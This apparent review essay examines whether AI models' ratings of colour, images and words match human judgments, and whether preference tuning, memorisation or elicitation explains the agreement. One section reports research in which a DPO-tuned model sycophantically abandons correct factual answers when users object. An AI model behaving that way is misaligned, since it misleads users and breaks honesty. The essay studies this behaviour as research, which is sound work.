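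GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.46, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.41, and GPT-4o-mini's at 0.29. Pixtral, the only open-weight general-purpose model in the test, reached 0.14, so GPT-4o-mini was closer to Pixtral than to GPT-4o. These are older models, and a single open-weight model can't represent the whole group.

PickScore, a small model trained on people's choices between images, had the highest correlation, at 0.50. GPT-4o had a slightly higher Cohen's kappa than PickScore, 0.18 compared with 0.16. No model was close to human agreement. When college students rated some of the same pairs, their ratings correlated with the AI researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute.

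The large models also connected the attributes differently than people did. People's overall ratings were strongly related to every attribute except whether the requested objects appeared, whereas Claude's overall ratings were closely tied to that one. The models agreed with people most on this attribute, so Claude may have relied too heavily on what it could assess well.

### Describing images correctly

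The best proprietary models also clearly led on a test of detailed description. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to describe 1,038 complex images, including crowded scenes, documents, charts and app screens. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked each description against a list of about ten facts. The best proprietary model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 70.07%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 61.61%.

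The best open-weight model did better than 8 of the 14 proprietary ones, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-Plus, a proprietary model from the same developer, had the same overall score. The gap of 8.46 points is therefore between a few leading models, mainly from ByteDance and Google, and the rest.

The scoring rule also magnifies small differences. Each image has some essential facts and some details that models often get wrong. If a description misses any essential fact, its score is zero. Otherwise the score is the share of difficult details it gets right:

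$$S = G \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i.$$

Here $G$ is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 if not, and $e_i$ is 1 if detail $i$ is right and 0 if not. An image has about four essential facts on average. If a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 0.95⁴ = 81% of images. At 92%, it passes 72%. A three-point difference in accuracy on individual facts becomes a difference of nearly ten points in the pass rate, before details are counted.

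Wei and colleagues designed this rule to reflect how people react to errors, since a single wrong digit can make a description of a financial table useless. But the facts it checks are either true or false, so a person who miscounted the chairs in a crowded room would fail just as a model would. The benchmark therefore measures whether a description is correct, and a model could do well on it without judging color or similarity as people do. Its reference descriptions also average 770 words, far more than most people would write about a picture.

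The evidence that the scores match human preferences is limited. Wei and colleagues compared them with ratings from Vision Arena, where people choose between models' answers about images. Only five models appeared in both rankings, which placed them in the same order. None of the five came from ByteDance or Google, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would prefer the models at the top of the ranking. It also measures preferences between answers, not perceptual judgments.

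The way the researchers built the benchmark may also have favored some models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 wrote the reference descriptions, and people only checked them. The researchers discarded any image on which the three models did not agree. Gemini and Seed models took the top four places. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not benefit in the same way, so having a related model help write the references can't be the whole explanation, but the references may still favor models that describe images in a similar style.

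### Why these gaps don't isolate RLHF

Suppose a proprietary model and an open-weight model have been tested under identical conditions. If $B$ is how well each base model would agree with people and $T$ is how much post-training changes that agreement, the gap between the finished models is

$$A_P - A_O = (B_P - B_O) + (T_P - T_O),$$

where $P$ stands for the proprietary model and $O$ for the open-weight one. A gap of zero could mean that post-training improved both models by 0.05, harmed both by 0.05 or did nothing to either. A large gap could come entirely from better pretraining.

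The comparisons suggest that good agreement with human judgments does not require proprietary post-training. Gemma 4 31B, running on a laptop, came within about 0.01 of gpt-5.5 in average F1, and Qwen matched Claude on colorfulness. Anyone choosing a model for these tasks has good reason to test both open-weight and proprietary models on a sample of human-labeled examples. Hilbig suggests using 100 to 300.

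PickScore's developers trained a general image model on people's choices between images. Parthasarathy and colleagues cite earlier work that found such models much closer to human preferences than the models they started from. This suggests that preference data could help when the training and the test use the same kind of judgment. Ordinary RLHF lacks that match, so PickScore's success is only weak evidence that RLHF would improve a model's judgments of contrast or color.

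Outside researchers could measure the effect of post-training by giving Hilbig's 34 tasks to both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can run the same test on their proprietary models.

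## Whether agreement reflects perception or learned preferences

If a tuned model rates colors much as people do, there are at least three possible explanations. Tuning may have made it easier to draw out what the model learned in pretraining. It may have taught the model to give the kind of answer that raters reward. Or the training data may have included the published ratings, and the model may be repeating them. Experiments can partly distinguish these explanations because each implies different results.

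### What each explanation predicts

If tuning only makes existing knowledge easier to elicit, a base model should match the tuned model once its prompt contains a few worked examples. Agreement should be about as good for stimuli that nobody has rated before as for stimuli with existing ratings. Tuning should also help with any judgment the base model failed to express, including ones unrelated to being a helpful assistant, such as whether lemon tastes more like lime or salt.

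If preference tuning teaches a model what raters reward, giving an untuned model worked examples shouldn't close the gap with the tuned one, because a few color ratings don't show which answers raters prefer. The gain from tuning should carry over to new stimuli, since a learned preference is a general tendency, but it should appear mainly where the perceptual judgment overlaps with what makes an answer good. Tuning might then help a model label offensive posts but leave its pitch ratings no better, or make them worse.

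If the model has memorized published ratings, its agreement with human judgments should be lower for new stimuli. A base model's pretraining data would probably include the same ratings, and worked examples might help it recall them. If memorization explains the agreement, then agreement should depend on whether the ratings were published, not on whether the judgment relates to helpfulness.

| Explanation | Base model with worked examples | New stimuli | Judgments unrelated to helpfulness |
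|---|---|---|---|
| Easier elicitation | Catches up with the tuned model | Agreement holds | Tuning helps if the base model struggled to answer |
| Learned preferences | Stays behind where raters' preferences matter | Gain from tuning holds | Little gain, or a loss |
| Memorized ratings | Does well if pretraining included the ratings | Agreement falls | Depends on whether the ratings were public |

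The explanations can also be true together. Tuning could, for example, make memorized ratings easier to retrieve. To detect this, researchers would need to test a base model and its tuned version on both published and new ratings. If $T$ is the tuned model's agreement with people and $B$ is the base model's, the part of the gain that depends on published ratings is

$$D = (T_{\text{published}} - B_{\text{published}}) - (T_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}}).$$

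Suppose tuning raises agreement from 0.5 to 0.8 on published ratings but only from 0.5 to 0.6 on new ones. The gains are 0.3 and 0.1, so $D$ is 0.2, and two-thirds of the apparent gain depends on the published ratings. The comparison is fair only if the new stimuli are about as hard as the published ones and their ratings about as reliable. No study of sensory ratings appears to have measured agreement before and after tuning on both published and new ratings.

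### Whether the model perceives anything

None of these explanations settles whether a model perceives. One view is that text carries a good deal of perceptual structure, because people write about what they see and hear, and the relations among colors or tones affect how they use words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered parts of the structure of color from text alone, and GPT-4's color ratings form the familiar color wheel. This matters more under some theories of meaning. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) draws on Terrence Deacon's idea that symbols get their significance from their place in a network of other symbols. If Deacon is right, a model that captures the relations between color words also captures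 much of their meaning.

The opposing view is that a model can match people's reports without perceiving anything. Theories of grounded cognition hold that sensory and emotional experience is part of a word's meaning, so a model trained only on text lacks something essential. Another argument, which needs no theory of meaning, is that distances in the LAB color system correlated with people's similarity ratings almost as well as GPT-4's ratings did, yet nobody thinks the distance formula sees color. Rotating the color wheel also doesn't change similarity scores, so a model could get a perfect score with red and cyan swapped, and the score would not show that either color looked like anything to it.

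The two views are compatible because they mostly concern different questions. Experiments can measure how much perceptual structure a model recovers from text, but comparing ratings can't show whether the model experiences anything. A model could agree with people perfectly without perceiving, or it could perceive in some way and use the rating scale badly.

### Worked examples

The evidence from worked examples mostly supports the elicitation explanation, but some of it suggests that tuning can make a model's associations less human. Chlapanis and colleagues asked models for the properties, situations or associations that abstract words such as "justice" brought to mind. Another model then sorted the answers into four kinds: sensorimotor, emotional or internal, social, and purely verbal. For each kind, the researchers correlated its share of the model's answers with its share of people's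 answers across 293 words.

The best of 21 models reached an average correlation of 0.38, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few answers about emotions and internal states. However, when the prompt included three worked examples, base models scored 0.41 and 0.45, higher than their tuned versions.

Chlapanis and colleagues caution that examples prime the answers. But copying the same mix of properties for every word would not raise these correlations, because they depend on which words get which kind of property. The examples must therefore have helped the base models in some way other than this copying. If tuning had taught human-like associations, the base models should have remained behind the tuned models even with examples.

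This agrees with the earlier comparison of objects, in which Gemma's internal representations matched people's choices almost as well before tuning as after. Calibrating survey answers by regression also recovered some agreement without retraining, although part of the gain came from flattening the answers.

### Memorized ratings

Contamination is a reasonable worry. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and reported that the models could recall the questions, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Still, knowing a famous questionnaire is much easier than remembering the average rating of each of thousands of words.

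Memorization probably doesn't explain most of the agreement, because models that had memorized published ratings should match people about equally well on every property. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared models with the Lancaster norms and with the Glasgow Norms, which rate 5,553 words on nine properties, including familiarity and emotional arousal. The models matched people well on non-sensory properties but less well on sensory and motor ones, although both sets of ratings were public.

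Some of the sensory correlations are too low for a model that had memorized the human ratings and could retrieve them. The Lancaster norms were published in 2020, yet GPT-3.5's ratings for touch correlated with them at −0.10. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between GPT-4o-mini's visual ratings and people's. In contrast, GPT-4's pitch judgments agreed very well with human data that Marjieh's team had newly collected.

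Memorization is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these older models agree with human ratings. Newer models may have memorized more, and there is less evidence about them. Conde and colleagues recommend searching the training data for the ratings, which researchers can do when the developer publishes that data, as the Allen Institute does for Olmo.

### Ratings compared with similarity structure

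A model can also match people's ratings without organizing the items as people do. Bollepally and colleagues tested this with 240 sentences, some ordinary and others idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or in Gen Z slang. People and models rated each sentence from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how loud, sentimental or concerning it was. Each of the 211 participants rated about 32 sentences, so each sentence had around 28 raters.

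The researchers compared the ratings in two ways. For surface similarity, they averaged the ratings within each category of sentence and correlated the 40 averages. For similarity structure, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), calculating the distances between sentences across all 40 questions. They also repeated the test with a stricter prompt that required a number from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence reason.

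| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Ratings, stricter prompt | Structure, first prompt | Structure, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Ratings matched better than structure in every case except Llama with the first prompt. The structure score can also change substantially with the prompt. For Llama, the stricter prompt lowered it by 0.30 and left the rating score almost unchanged.

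The gap between the two measures is partly a matter of arithmetic. Within a category, write the rating of sentence $s$ on question $q$ as $a_q + u_{sq}$, where $a_q$ is the average for that question and $u_{sq}$ is what is particular to the sentence. The distance between sentences $s$ and $t$ is then

$$d_{st} = \sqrt{\sum_q \left(u_{sq} - u_{tq}\right)^2}.$$

A category's average ratings cancel out when its sentences are compared with each other. A model that had learned only how people usually answer each question could match the averages perfectly by giving every sentence in a category the same 40 ratings. The distances between those sentences would all be zero, so the ratings would have no similarity structure. Good agreement on average ratings can therefore come from learned conventions of answering, with little information about the individual sentences.

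It is unclear how far the models fall short of people, because Bollepally and colleagues give the agreement between two groups of people on structure as 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4's 0.63 is far below the first range but only modestly below the second. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether tuning widened the gap. The study is also more about slang and sarcasm than sights or sounds.

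The Grounding Gap found a similar contrast on more sensory material. Its 21 models did badly at listing properties freely but much better at rating 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including color, touch and taste or smell. The best model came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in two Gemma 3 models that tracked some of these dimensions, and strengthening those features made the models produce more properties of the matching kind. The models seem to have the information but make little use of it unless asked for it directly.

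### When a photograph makes the rating worse

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) found that showing models an image often reduced their agreement with human ratings of words. If agreement depended on perception, images should have helped. The researchers asked five models that accept images to rate about 2,100 English words for how concrete they are and how easily they bring a mental image to mind. The models rated each word with no image, with a blank or noisy one, or with a photograph retrieved for that word. The task was to rate the word, whatever the image showed.

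The researchers measured the typical size of the error on the rating scale:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-h_i)^2},$$

where $m_i$ is the model's rating and $h_i$ is the human average. Unlike a correlation, this error grows if a model rates everything too high. The table compares no image with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Concreteness runs from 1 to 5 and imagery from 1 to 7.

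| Model | Abstract words: no image | Abstract words: photo | Concrete words: no image | Concrete words: photo | Low imagery: no image | Low imagery: photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 2.67 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.77 | 1.59 | 1.93 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 1.91 | 1.87 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 2.03 | 3.07 |
| Pixtral 12B | 1.56 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 2.68 | 2.67 |
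| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.77 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 2.34 |

Photographs helped three of the five models with concrete words but hurt three on abstract words and four on words that are hard to picture. The main reason is that photographs raised the ratings. Models rated a word like "nature" as more concrete when it appeared beside a picture of trees.

The errors for imagery are large. People's ratings of the words have a standard deviation of 1.44, so giving every word the average rating would produce an error of 1.44. Across the full set of words, all five models did worse than that when given ImageNet photographs, and three did slightly better without an image. The models still put the words in roughly the right order, and the order sometimes improved even as the error grew.

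Jiang and colleagues also had 50 participants rate 500 of the words with either a blank image or a photograph. Photographs raised people's ratings too, but usually by less than they raised the models'. When the photograph was unrelated to the word, human ratings rose by an average of 0.05 points, while the models' rose by 0.30 to 1.65. The human comparison covers only imagery, and the three researchers who judged whether each picture was relevant agreed only moderately.

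The errors seem to come partly from how the models interpreted the request. Telling them that the image might be irrelevant reduced some of the errors, most consistently for words that are hard to picture. But the photographs also affected the internal states of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, and not just its final answers. Jiang and colleagues trained simple predictors on those states and found that the human ratings were harder to recover when the input included a real photograph.

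Tuning may have contributed by teaching models to treat any attached image as relevant, since users who send a picture usually want the assistant to look at it. If so, a learned preference made a perceptual rating worse. But the study included only instruction-tuned models, so it has no base model to test this against.

Training on images doesn't reliably help, even when models are tested without a picture that could distract them. The text-only Qwen2.5 had a concreteness error of 0.75, compared with 0.98 for Qwen2.5-VL without an image. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports a small benefit on PerceptualQA, a set of questions about sensory properties. Vicuna-7B scored 38.3%, its vision-trained counterpart LLaVA 41.6% and people 86%. But LLaVA's gain was larger on questions about the other senses (5.3 points) than on visual questions (2.7 points).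 If seeing images had produced the improvement, scores on visual questions should have risen most, so the extra training probably helped in some more general way.

### What annotators' choices can teach

The amount of perceptual information that preference data could contain depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. In *extension*, annotators apply the developers' own views to more cases than the developers have time to judge. In *evidence*, they supply information about facts or about what their community believes. In *authority*, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

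Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF assistant. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by whether their answers agreed with the researchers' at least 75% of the time. Such screening makes sense for company policy but would be a strange way to collect perceptual judgments. In a study of color ratings, it would tend to remove color-blind participants, who are not mistaken about how colors look to them.

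Anthropic's early work is closer to evidence, since it mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. A model trained on their choices could learn how ordinary people use those words. Coyne notes that when a language model does the judging instead, it applies meanings learned in pretraining, so its choices add no new human reports.

Annotators do not report how things look or sound to them in any of the three roles. Preference data will still contain some perceptual information by accident, for instance when a rater rejects an answer that calls a ripe lemon purple. The lack of direct perceptual reports supports the prediction that preferences alone should do little to improve a model's judgments of pitch or taste.

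### Sycophancy after preference tuning

Preference tuning can make a model agree with people more for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In sycophantic agreement, a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured this on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every tested model first answered correctly. They challenged each answer with 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake.

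Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR. Almost nothing in the preference data resembled the test. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in only 11 examples, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. The preferred answers were also no more agreeable than the rejected ones.

The cause seems to be a difference between the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. The reward that best explains such preferences is

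$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected models give to an answer. DPO therefore favors whatever the preferred model does more often, including habits that no single example displays. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on this half of the data alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers brought it down to 0.6%. Across 15 newly trained models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the result.

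DPO does not always increase sycophancy. In the official Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, sycophancy fell slightly after DPO while agreement with people about object similarity rose by 0.051, so greater sycophancy can't explain that gain.

Sycophancy can raise agreement only if the prompt reveals what the user thinks. A model tuned like Olmo 3 might well go along with a question such as "These two look almost the same, don't they?", but a request to rate the similarity of two hex codes from 0 to 1 contains no opinion to agree with. Researchers could check for sycophancy by putting a deliberately wrong rating in the prompt and seeing whether the model follows it.

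The way the habit spread also makes one of the tests described above less decisive. If the model that writes the preferred answers is closer to people in its color judgments than the model that writes the rejected ones, the student might move closer to people too, even though no example mentions color. An improvement on a judgment unrelated to helpfulness would then not prove that tuning had only made old knowledge easier to elicit. Blank and colleagues tested only sycophancy, in students of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether perceptual judgments spread this way.

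### Reward models and human preferences

Post-training makes a model a better starting point for predicting which answers people prefer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained different versions of Llama 3.1 8B as reward models on the same set of preferences. They tested each one on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers, one better than the other, so guessing would score 50%.

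| Starting model | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

A gain like this is expected because the post-training data and the benchmark contain similar material. A model trained on many good refusals will more easily learn which of two refusals is better. The largest gains were in safety and hard chat, which Ahrabian and colleagues attribute to the number of related examples in the model's training data. Scores on easy chat hardly changed because the base model already did well there.

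The gain came from SFT, however, which raised the average by 11.3 points. DPO, the preference stage, then lowered it by 2.6 points, and RLVR lowered it by another 1.4. The stages can be compared in only one set of checkpoints, so this may not hold for other models. But it shows that preference tuning can fail to improve even the prediction of preferences.

These scores are very weak evidence about perception, because a model can recognize the better of two answers without knowing how similar orange looks to red.

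### Training on perceptual judgments

Researchers can also train models on perceptual judgments directly, and here the gains are much clearer. The method can look a lot like preference tuning, in which a reward model learns to score preferred answers above rejected ones. *Beginning with You* (2025) trains an image model on about 20,000 sets of three images, for which people had said which of two variations looked more like a reference image. In slightly simplified notation, it minimizes

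$$L_{\text{perceptual}} = \max\big(0,\; m-(d_{\text{other}}-d_{\text{chosen}})\big),$$

where $d_{\text{chosen}}$ is the model's distance from the reference to the image people chose, $d_{\text{other}}$ is its distance to the other image, and the margin $m$ is 0.05. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.32, the loss is 0.03, and training pulls the chosen image closer or pushes the other away. Both methods learn from people's choices between two things. But only the second uses choices about how things look.

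Earlier work suggested that image models already contain much of the information they need to match human judgments. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that a linear transformation, fitted to people's odd-one-out choices, greatly improved agreement on images left out of the fitting and on two other sets of human judgments. A linear transformation can only reweight and combine what the model already represents. In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained whole image models on human similarity judgments. These models became better at counting objects, estimating depth and finding matching images, and mostly kept their abilities on other tasks, including those with medical images.

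The most extensive successor is AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They fitted a "teacher" model to the human odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They then used the teacher to label many more image triplets and trained other image models to match its outputs, including its uncertainty.

To test the results, the researchers collected new human judgments at different levels of detail. On broad distinctions, such as those between animals and vehicles, the original models agreed with the majority choice 36–57% of the time and the AligNet versions 66–69%. Agreement among people was 62%, but a model can score higher than that. The AligNet models' uncertainty also tracked how long people took to answer, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 on the broad distinctions, compared with −0.01 to 0.18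 for the original models. The training did not include response times, so the models had learned something about which choices people find hard.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original image models, but did clearly worse than the AligNet versions. Both Gemini models were post-trained assistants, so ordinary post-training had not given them the level of agreement with human judgments that direct training on similarity judgments provides. The comparison may have put the Gemini models at a disadvantage, though, because they had to answer in words, while the researchers read the other models' choices from their internal representations.

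Good agreement after this kind of training is weaker evidence about the original model. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) shows that image models organize the THINGS images quite differently at first, with correlations typically between 0.2 and 0.5, but look much more alike after being fitted to human choices. A flexible enough transformation can therefore add human-like similarity structure to a model as well as reveal structure it already had. This weakens the interpretation of the 2022 result as elicitation.

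For language models, the closest equivalents are Centaur's training on participants' responses and the rating experiment by Wu and colleagues. In the rating experiment, the ranking of words by how well GPT-4o-mini agreed with people before training was almost unrelated to the ranking afterward (a correlation of −0.05). If training had merely made existing knowledge easier to express, the ranking would probably have changed less, although learning to use the rating scale could also have reordered it. Training on sensory questions and answers changed the ranking much less (a correlation of 0.66).

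Training on Dutch sensory ratings alone also raised the model's agreement with people about the structure of English movement ratings, which it had not been trained on, from 0.11 to 0.35. No one appears to have run the obvious control, which is to train the same model on a similar amount of ordinary preference data and then have it rate the same words.
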